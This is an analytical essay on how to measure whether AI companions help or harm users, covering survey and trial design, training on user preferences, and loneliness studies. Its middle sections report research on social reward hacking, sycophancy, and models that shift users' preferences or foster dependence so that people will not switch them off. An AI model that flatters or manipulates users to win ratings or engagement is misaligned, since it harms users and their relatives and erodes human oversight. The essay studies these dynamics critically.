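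Adding up life satisfaction also misses value that nobody feels. In Kagan's example, the wife enjoys her affair, the children get the car, and the neighbours get their donations, so the household might have a higher total satisfaction than an honest one.

### Asking the people on the other side

A more direct approach is to ask both people in a relationship about it. A user names a few people who matter to him, and researchers ask each of them, in confidence, how close they feel to him and how often he discusses his decisions with them or listens to theirs. The 12-item Lubben scale already has suitable questions. Researchers could avoid mentioning AI to these people, to keep their opinions of chatbots from affecting their answers.

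This could even have exposed the deception in Kagan's example, where the businessman believed that his wife loved him. She might have admitted on a confidential form that she didn't. One person's answers can sometimes reveal a relational good that the other person's feelings fail to track. Researchers have no equivalent check on an AI companion, because it would fill in the form with whatever its training and instructions made likely.

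Surveying both people has practical drawbacks. A married woman who hides her AI partner from her husband won't want researchers to write to him, and they would have to respect that. The loneliest users may have nobody to name. People will also tend to name the relatives they get on with, so the survey would miss a brother who has already drifted away.

Even a good survey of both partners can't show what the companion caused, because people may turn to a companion when a marriage is already failing. Showing that takes an experiment, but the usual kind, which gives the companion to randomly chosen individuals, can mislead. Suppose a husband gets the companion and his wife is in the comparison group. If his use makes her less satisfied, she lowers that group's average and makes the companion look better. In the extreme case, where everyone in the comparison group is married to a user and loses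 0.2 points, a companion that raises its users' satisfaction by 0.5 will appear to raise it by 0.7.

Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole households. In some households one member gets the companion, in others nobody does, and everyone answers the survey. Friendship groups are harder to randomise because they overlap, but a university could assign whole student halls. It could also vary the share of students in each hall who get a companion, since the effect on other students may depend on that share. If one student in ten stays in to chat with an AI, probably little changes for the rest, but if nearly everyone does, a student who still wants to go out may have nobody to go with.

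Losses spread over several people are hard to detect. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is fairly typical, researchers need about 250 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the widower's gain of 0.5. They need about 1,600 relatives in each group for the same chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 among relatives. A trial with 250 users per group and one relative for each would therefore probably show a clear benefit to users and no significant effect on their families, even if the families lost more in total.

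A trial would need about 25,000 families in each group to show that a family total as small as −0.1 is below zero, and more if relatives' scores tend to rise and fall together. Asking everyone for a score beforehand would reduce these numbers, but not enough to make such trials routine. For most companions, then, nobody will know the WELLBY total with any confidence, and a company would do better to look for substantial harm to relatives than to try to calculate the exact total.

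The easiest remedy is to report human ties separately from the wellbeing score. Zhang and colleagues did this by keeping the number of close relatives and friends out of their six-item average. They could then test whether using chatbots for companionship made up for having few people to confide in. They found no sign that it did, although a survey taken at one time can't settle the question.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants the WHO-5, the eight-item UCLA scale, the six-item Lubben scale and a short measure of depression and anxiety, then combined the answers into separate scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to the social score. But that score combines how lonely people felt with how many people they had in their lives, so a drop in loneliness could have hidden a loss of friends. It also includes the item about finding companionship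 when one wants it, which the AI itself could have improved.

A count of human ties also has limits. It doesn't measure their quality, and some people are better off with fewer ties, such as a woman who finds the confidence to leave a controlling boyfriend after talking it over with an AI companion. So a fall in the count should prompt questions rather than be automatically treated as harm. Still, a company could add the count to its next release test without contacting users' relatives. The test would need six more questions, answered with exact numbers instead of Lubben's bands, and an instruction to count people and AIs separately.

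## What happens when a companion is trained on what users like

When a company surveys people about their friends as part of a release test, its model has already learned how to talk to users from many thousands of choices between replies. Each choice records only which reply someone liked when they read it.

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister, skips the sister's birthday dinner and asks her AI companion whether she was right to stay away. The companion writes two replies, one telling her she was right to protect her evening and the other asking how her sister might have felt. She picks the one she prefers. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, which it then uses to train the language model.

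Suppose a user has fallen out with her sister and picks the companion's reply she likes best. Her choice is a proxy for what is good for her, used because it is easier to measure. But she chooses in a few seconds, before she can know whether the reply will help the sisters make up, which may take weeks. Her choice is also a self-report, so it shows which reply she likes, but she doesn't know what her sister is thinking, and being flattered can feel a lot like being understood. The reward model copies these faults, and the training algorithm makes them worse because it searches for whatever scores well and has no other information about what is good for her.

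Repeatedly training a companion on the replies users prefer adds a problem that more careful raters wouldn't fix. The company releases a version, people talk to it for months, and the company uses their choices between replies to train the next one. After six months of replies that take her side, a user may come to expect them and choose them more often, which will look to the company like progress.

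### When the user changes

Engineers often write the goal of a system that acts again and again as a discounted sum of rewards:

expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first reply, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. If γ is 0, only the reward for the first reply counts. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 replies later still counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

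This assumes that the same fixed standard produces every reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They write θ for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences, and they let the AI's actions change it. If the user judges each reply a by the standards she has at that moment, the sum becomes

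R(a₀; θ₀) + γR(a₁; θ₁) + γ²R(a₂; θ₂) + …

A model can now raise the total by writing better replies or by turning the user into someone who is easier to please.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he scores it −100. But it also makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. Take 0 as the score for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues use no discount and simply stop counting after a fixed number of steps, so the loss and the gain cancel over two steps, and from the third step onwards the system does better by converting him. With a discount and no end date, converting him is worth

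−100 + 100γ + 100γ² + … = −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ)

which is positive whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9 it comes to 800.

They also prove a more general result for a simple case, in which a person has two possible sets of standards and can't return to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, then the change always increases total reward over a long enough horizon. This is because a one-off loss of C is recovered after C/g conversations if each conversation gains g. Suppose that getting a user more attached loses 30 rating points in awkward early conversations and adds one point to each later one. The loss is recovered after 30 later conversations, or about a month of daily use.

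Making a companion look only one reply ahead would not stop it from influencing users, because some forms of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the site its readers' trust later, so a system with a short horizon will favour it and one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Flattery is probably similar. Training on ratings of single replies encourages it, while tuning for how many users remain after three months might weed out flattery that users tire of. But that tuning would also give the company a reason to favour, in its product tests, versions that leave people wanting AI companionship more than they did before, so no choice of horizon avoids both problems.

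Another option is to change whose judgement counts. Holding a companion to the user's original standards can lock the user into them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a man called Charlie wanted at the start. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. Using his final standards is worse, because any influence is then acceptable as long as he ends up pleased. The researchers think ordinary training on people's choices resembles this, since raters judge a reply after it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

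They compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one permits a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system at all. In Bob's case, it permits the system only to do nothing.

The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the conspiracy theories were swimming lessons that Bob dreads and then comes to love, the influence would look admirable, even with all the numbers unchanged. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, and writing it as an equation doesn't solve it.

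The companion's influence on users also limits what wellbeing scores can fix. A questionnaire given a month later covers a longer period, but by then the companion may have changed the standards the user applies when answering.

### Social reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers didn't want. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it has more mess to clean up. In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues warn of a social version, in which cues such as flattery get the AI longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings but harm the user in the long term. Con artists do something similar on purpose, and romance fraud cost British victims £94.7 million in about a year.

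An AI can manipulate users without anyone intending it to. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be the most worrying case, because people can at least recognise and guard against a con artist.

Kirk and colleagues count sycophancy and emotional tactics that discourage users from leaving as forms of social reward hacking. Under corrigibility, an old principle in AI safety, people should be able to change a system or switch it off without it resisting. A companion doesn't have to resist if its users would be too heartbroken to switch it off. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that every developer sees a problem here. They quote Replika's chief executive on a companion that is always there and never criticises: "how can you not fall in love with that?"

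The term "reward hacking" is easy to overuse. To show that a companion is reward hacking, researchers have to find both that its social behaviour raises the reward and that this behaviour leaves users worse off later. The term doesn't apply to a warm companion that gets good ratings and leaves people no worse off.

### Sycophancy

The clearest evidence that what people like can conflict with what is good for them comes from research on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared the replies of 11 leading models with human judgements. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models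 sided with them 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

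Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the AI more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many called it "objective" or "honest" when it was echoing their own view. A company choosing between the two versions by either user ratings or intention to return would have kept the sycophantic one, though neither measure includes the views of the other person in the quarrel.

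The size of the harm is uncertain. The experiments used a critical AI for comparison because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical AI pushing people to apologise, including some in the real conflicts who may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence in this respect, because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong in each of them. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, and the models tested, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current.

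Chatbots can also help people reconcile. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes a man who used ChatGPT to work out how he and his wife had misread each other. He said therapy had taught him to use ChatGPT that way instead of seeking validation from it.

Making a companion sound less friendly probably won't fix sycophancy. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply from warm and human to neutral and machine-like, its effect on people's judgement hardly changed. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but it swayed them just as much.

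However, warmth and sycophancy seem to go together inside models. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model from very cold to very warm in the British study of relationship-seeking, its average score on standard tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. So a developer who only wants a friendlier companion may also get a more flattering one.

### A month with a warmer or a cooler AI

Kirk and colleagues had people talk to an affectionate AI for a month to see whether they would get tired of it, which one conversation can't show.

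The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal state while it writes. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta, made it more sociable and more likely to claim feelings and a life of its own, while subtracting it made the model cool and formal. The researchers used five settings, from −1 (most relationship-avoiding) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). They preferred this to written instructions because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked the steered model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, its behaviour barely changed.

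The study had 3,534 participants in two trials. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered a survey about a month later. Each trial randomized which version people got, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the AI had a memory of earlier conversations.

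People rated the AI from 0 to 100 after every conversation. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings for the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings for the relationship-avoiding ones rose at about the same rate. They never found the relationship-seeking versions noticeably more helpful.

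Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Every Friday, people rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose over the month for everyone, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI. People also felt better understood by the relationship-seeking versions, by 10 points, but this feeling weakened over the weeks.

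The warm versions also changed what people thought and wanted. People rated the AI 14 points closer to a friend than a tool, and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their belief that AI systems really are conscious rose by 5 points. These changes took only a few hours of conversation spread over a month, though a single session had no detectable effect on that belief or on wanting companionship. Carroll and colleagues model this kind of change as a shift in θ.

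Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in emotional or social health between the warm and cool versions. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05, so a large average effect over a month is unlikely. People left each conversation with a warm version in a slightly better mood, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank.

People who spent the month discussing personal and emotional matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group improved and the emotional group did no better or worse. So the emotional conversations may not have harmed people, only failed to help them as arguing about policy did. But people were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start.

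### Liking, wanting and the number needed to harm

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave the next cigarette and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split. They used people's ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was as a measure of liking, used separation distress as a measure of wanting, and worked out whether each person's trend went up or down:

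| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 14% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 18% |

They treat the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependence. To compare versions, they borrowed a figure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more would show the pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The difference was larger, about one in 11 or 9 percentage points, between people who talked about their emotions with a relationship-seeking AI and people who talked about policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Most real companionship looks more like emotional conversation with a relationship-seeking AI.

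"Harm" is a strong word for this, because the classification is based only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point counts as showing signs of dependence. Sadness at the end of the week is also an imprecise measure of wanting, since people feel sad at the end of a holiday without being dependent on it.

The statistical tests were one-sided, so they checked only for an effect in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance if there were no real effect. The p-value for the 23 was 0.025, so a two-sided test would have put it at about 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The p-value for the 11 was 0.002, which would still be well below the cutoff if doubled.

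The results of the study's one behavioural measure are less alarming than those of the questionnaires. At the end, people could say goodbye to the AI or just leave. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye. Users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so overall, partly because many users of the coldest version said goodbye too. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but this again compares groups that weren't randomly assigned.

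It is also unclear how far these results apply to the companions people actually use. The model was far smaller than the leading systems even then, the participants were paid to take part, and probably few of them were looking for a companion. A lonely person who picks a character and talks to it for two hours a night might benefit much more, or become much more dependent.

### Which version a company would keep

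Imagine that a company had run this trial on its own product and had to choose between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

| What the company goes by | Result | Version it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First-session ratings | Relationship-seeking 11 points more engaging | Relationship-seeking |
| Month-end ratings | Relationship-seeking 4 points more engaging | Relationship-seeking |
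| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference | Either |
| Separation distress, if it counts as a cost | Relationship-seeking 6 points higher | Relationship-avoiding |

Waiting a month to collect the ratings doesn't change which option wins, but its lead shrinks. At the same rate, the lead would have disappeared after about twelve more sessions, though it might just as well have levelled off.

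The timing of the ratings matters more when warmth has a drawback. Suppose the warm version makes more mistakes, which annoys users enough to lower its rating by 6 points. It still rates 5 points higher than the other version after the first session (11 − 6), but 2 points lower at the end of the month (4 − 6). On these figures, a company that trains on first impressions values warmth at 11 points instead of 4, which is nearly three times too much.

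The tie on wellbeing is a problem for people who want to rely on wellbeing scores. Both versions would pass a release test that only blocks versions which leave users worse off, and the company could then go back to choosing by ratings. A reward that adds flourishing to engagement, like the one Ruan and colleagues propose, would also favor the more engaging version, because equal flourishing scores cancel out however heavily the company weights them. To keep the cooler version, a company would have to think that attachment without any benefit is bad in itself, which the questionnaires can't establish.

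A company choosing among the five versions by ratings would have kept the moderately warm one, at +0.5, because people found the warmest version slightly excessive. Attachment and the wish for future companionship also peaked at about +0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so developers had already moved more than halfway to that level, intentionally or not.

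The trial shows which version ratings would select, but the researchers set the warmth by hand, so it doesn't show that training on ratings produces this behaviour. They also fixed how often people talked to the companion, so the trial can't show which version people would have used most. This matters because engagement metrics may track how much users want a companion more closely than how much they like it. A user who enjoys a companion less each week but misses it more would look like a success if measured by daily visits.

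### What developers say they measure

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025. In March, its leaders began to get strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company later withdrew an update that had made the model too agreeable.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it responded to this by changing how it uses feedback, and that it is working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and it has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

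Return visits are still an engagement metric. They are a fair sign of usefulness when someone wants help with lab results but a poor one when someone wants company, because sycophancy made people in the *Science* experiments more inclined to come back. OpenAI also argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT truly helps will subscribe long term. They will, but people who have grown attached to it may also keep subscribing.

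OpenAI has since begun testing for emotional dependence directly. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. With that update, OpenAI introduced a test of "emotional reliance", in which another AI checks whether the model's replies break company rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, at about the same time, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of emotional dependence. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

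OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update, describes a test in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad behaviour over a long conversation. The larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke the rules on emotional reliance in 3.9% of its messages, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two models largely comparable on this test and says it saw no increase in rule-breaking replies when it tried the new one on real users. The test cases are deliberately hard, so neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use.

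A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. For users it believes to be under 18, the company also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

These tests are useful, and a rule against encouraging dependence is the kind of condition the reformers want. But the tests measure what the model writes. They might miss a companion that never breaks a rule but is pleasant enough every night that its user stops calling anyone else. The GPT-5.6 document contains no results on how people were doing after a month with the model.

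Some developers have published research on their users' wellbeing. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, though this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which covers about 2,000 users of its assistant Claude, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI, including how intentionally they used it, than to how much they used Claude.

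If that finding holds up, it counts against treating either more or fewer minutes of use as the sign of a good companion, since a company that halved everyone's time might not improve anyone's life. But the link could easily run the other way, because people whose lives are going well may find it easier to be deliberate about AI. The finding is also about users' habits, so to learn whether Claude's manner makes a difference, Anthropic would need to give different versions of Claude to similar people and compare their scores.

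No maker of a dedicated companion app seems to have published a wellbeing study comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although Kuyda has talked about a metric for flourishing.

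## Whether companions ease loneliness or displace human contact

Companies that make AI companions publish little about their users' wellbeing, so most of what we know about companions and loneliness comes from university researchers. They have mainly tested two hypotheses. The **social compensation** hypothesis is that people with few friends have the most to gain from a companion, because it can provide some of what they lack. The **displacement** hypothesis is that a companion takes time or effort that would have gone to other people, so its users end up with less human contact.

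Researchers usually present these as rivals, but both can be true, even of one person. A companion can change someone's loneliness in two ways:

change in loneliness = (hours of contact lost × loneliness each hour prevented) − relief from the companion

Suppose a companion lowers a woman's loneliness score by 3 points, but she also starts seeing her friends two hours less a week, and each lost hour raises her score by 2 points. Her score rises by 1 point overall. A man who sees nobody has no hours to lose, so the same companion lowers his score by the full 3 points, at least until it stops him from looking for friends. To separate the two effects, a study has to measure loneliness and human contact separately and last long enough for contact to change, and few studies do both.

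Companions could displace human contact even without taking up time that users would have spent with other people. Users might feel they have had enough company for the day, or get used to avoiding the unpredictability of other people. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School adds that users who look after a companion that seems to need them may have less care left for anyone else.

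### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The most favourable evidence comes from short experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited 601 people online to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. They excluded many for failing a comprehension check or seeing through a deception, which left 227. Loneliness scores ran from 0 to 100:

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
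|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a stranger did. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it helped more than YouTube, since only the chatbot's effect was statistically significant. That inference is weak because the two falls in loneliness differ by just 3.7 points, which could well be chance in such small groups, based on the reported test statistics.

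A larger experiment gives firmer results. In it, 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, and barely changed with a bot that only helped with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage over the assistant was 0.38 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. When people rated how heard they felt, the companion averaged 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. So a warm manner seems to ease loneliness for the moment. Asking about loneliness before and after a chat might prompt people to report an improvement, but the researchers also found the benefit when they asked only afterwards.

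In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes every day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by about 6 points (0.20 standard deviations) during the average chat, and people who had just finished chatting were less lonely than the comparison group. Neither result shows whether the relief lasts until the next day.

But that comparison measures the chatbot users just after a chat, when they felt least lonely. If the relief had lasted, they should also have been less lonely than the comparison group before the next chat, but they don't seem to have been. Their scores before chats averaged 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, perhaps because a daily check-in feels like attention. In a later review, De Freitas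 accepts that the relief is short-term rather than lasting.

### Trials lasting weeks

Three longer trials offer evidence on whether daily use changes how lonely people are in general. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI using ChatGPT. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games such as Wordle. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial at the university in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a fellow student.

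| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Loneliness | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Nine versions of ChatGPT use, no group without it | Fell slightly overall (−0.02) | Fell slightly overall (−0.02) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, of whom 155 finished, 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference | No significant difference in social health |
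| UBC | 296 new students, 2 weeks, daily messages | A random fellow student, or a one-sentence diary | Fell about 2% with the chatbot or diary, 9% with a student | A third of those paired with a student swapped contact details |

Everyone in the first trial used a chatbot, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of chatbots from the overall changes. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain those changes.

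The link between longer daily use and worse outcomes, including more loneliness and less socialising, may not be causal, because people chose how long to talk. Their average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Someone with few plans for the month might both talk for longer and grow lonelier, regardless of any effect from the chatbot.

The researchers did randomise whether people spoke or typed to ChatGPT and what they talked about. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything (by 0.03 on a four-point scale), but less dependent on the chatbot. People who spoke to it were less dependent on it and a little less lonely than people who typed. This is evidence against the assumption that a more humanlike companion must be worse.

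These comparisons hold minutes of use equal, though, and a companion's design affects how long people use it. People given an emotionally engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed. If longer chats do harm, comparing people at equal minutes leaves out the harm an engaging voice does by keeping them talking.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial has a proper comparison group but is small. With 78 people using Replika and 77 playing word games, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. It could easily have missed an effect the size of the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured over a week, and it was even less likely to detect a slow loss of friends. The trial shows only that a large benefit or harm over three weeks is unlikely.

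One difference was that, after one week and again after two, Replika users agreed more strongly than the players that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater wish to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of displacement. But the questions don't mention people, so Replika might have left its users wanting more company without making them any more likely to ring a friend.

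Users' testimonials, even sincere ones, may not be enough to show whether companions ease loneliness or displace human contact. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no differently on a separate scale of social health.

The student trial is the most discouraging for companions, because Li's team designed the chatbot, called Sam, to be an ideal friend. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the diary. But after two weeks, Sam had reduced loneliness no more than the diary had. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, both kinds of chat involved eight to ten messages a day, so the students weren't ignoring Sam.

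Li suspects that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", and the students did show it less empathy than they showed each other. If she is right, a company could make its companion more effective by having it claim to have troubles of its own, the sort of conduct the reformers want to stop. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, introduce you to other people and save you a seat. When two lonely students text each other, both can also benefit.

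The comparison also favoured the humans somewhat. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs first met briefly in person, and that the average participant was rarely very lonely to begin with. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Memory changed little in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, so the in-person meeting is probably the bigger concern. People and chatbots may have tied in the 15-minute experiment because participants there wrote to strangers on a research website rather than to someone they had met.

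Nicholas Epley, a psychologist who studies social connection, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of "being known by another person". The participants who rated De Freitas's companion at 71 out of 100 did feel heard. Perhaps feeling heard is enough to improve an evening, but people need someone who continues to know them if they are to be less lonely a month later.

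At least one longer trial has had better results for chatbots. In a six-week study cited in De Freitas's review, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students who got nothing, and felt more connected to their university. But the benefit may have come from having a daily routine rather than from the chatbot, a possibility Li's study included a diary group to rule out. Still, a companion designed to encourage students to take part in campus life might well do better than one designed to be a perfect friend.

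### People who chose a companion themselves

Trials mostly recruit people who were not looking for a companion. Surveys of existing users reach the people we most want to know about, but lonely people are more likely to become users, and this **selection** effect can make a helpful companion look harmful.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. The 11.8% who said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots had lower wellbeing than the rest, with a standardised coefficient of −0.48. Standardised coefficients put results from different questionnaires on a comparable scale, and values further from zero indicate a stronger link. More intensive use was generally associated with higher wellbeing (0.27). But the link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was stronger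 among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot.

Selection effects could explain all of these results. The companionship users had fewer friends and relatives to confide in, and people in distress have more to confide. The link between intensity and higher wellbeing may arise because the questionnaire partly measures pride in using chatbots, and contented people may be more likely to take pride in their hobbies.

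A further result in the paper shows how hard it is to tell the two hypotheses apart with such data. Leaving aside age, gender and so on, the researchers' equation was

wellbeing = 0.25 × intensity + 0.51 × network − 0.11 × intensity × network

Here "network" is the number of people the user can confide in, and both measures are in standard deviations from the average. The researchers interpret the last term as a sign of substitution. Each additional standard deviation of network size adds 0.62 to a light user's wellbeing (0.51 + 0.11) but only 0.40 to a heavy user's (0.51 − 0.11), so heavy use might be weakening the benefits of having friends.

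The same term is also consistent with compensation. Each step up in intensity goes with 0.36 more wellbeing for someone with a small network (0.25 + 0.11), but only 0.14 more for someone with a large one. Both readings follow from the same term, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor wellbeing. By this equation, such users do score below average, at −0.15, but light users with equally small networks score lower, at −0.87, so blaming the intensity is misleading. The article also says that users felt lonelier "after" seeking support from chatbots, but a survey taken once can't show which came first.

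For companionship use in particular, the study counts against compensation, because having few people to confide in mattered about as much for people who used chatbots for company as for everyone else. This is the most direct test of compensation so far, but selection affects it too, since the isolated people who turn to a chatbot for company may be the ones who mind isolation most.

### Which comes first

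Even without selection, loneliness and chatbot use could be linked because loneliness leads people to use chatbots. Researchers call this **reverse causation**, and following people over time helps to detect it.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Participants in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia each answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to be lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and steadier measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

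Folk told 404 Media that the effects between chatbot use and emotional isolation were small and similar in size in both directions. He wouldn't call the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be changing both. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. The more reliable measure detected only the path from disconnection to chatbot use, so that direction has somewhat better support. But a person can feel more isolated long before losing touch with anyone, and the single question might be detecting an early sign of disconnection.

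Both psychologists also worked on the student trial, so the two most prominent studies unfavourable to companions come partly from the same people. That doesn't make either study wrong, but it would be good for other groups to repeat them.

### The evidence for displacement

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), by much the same team as the Character.AI survey, makes the most explicit case that companions displace people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and got answers from 439 of them again about a year later. How people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing at the end. But at the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed path from chatbots through lost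 contact to wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This kind of calculation is called mediation analysis, and it assumes that the researchers have the direction of cause and effect right. The result here depends almost entirely on that assumption, because the team asked about time spent with others in person only in the second survey, so nobody knows whether that time had fallen.

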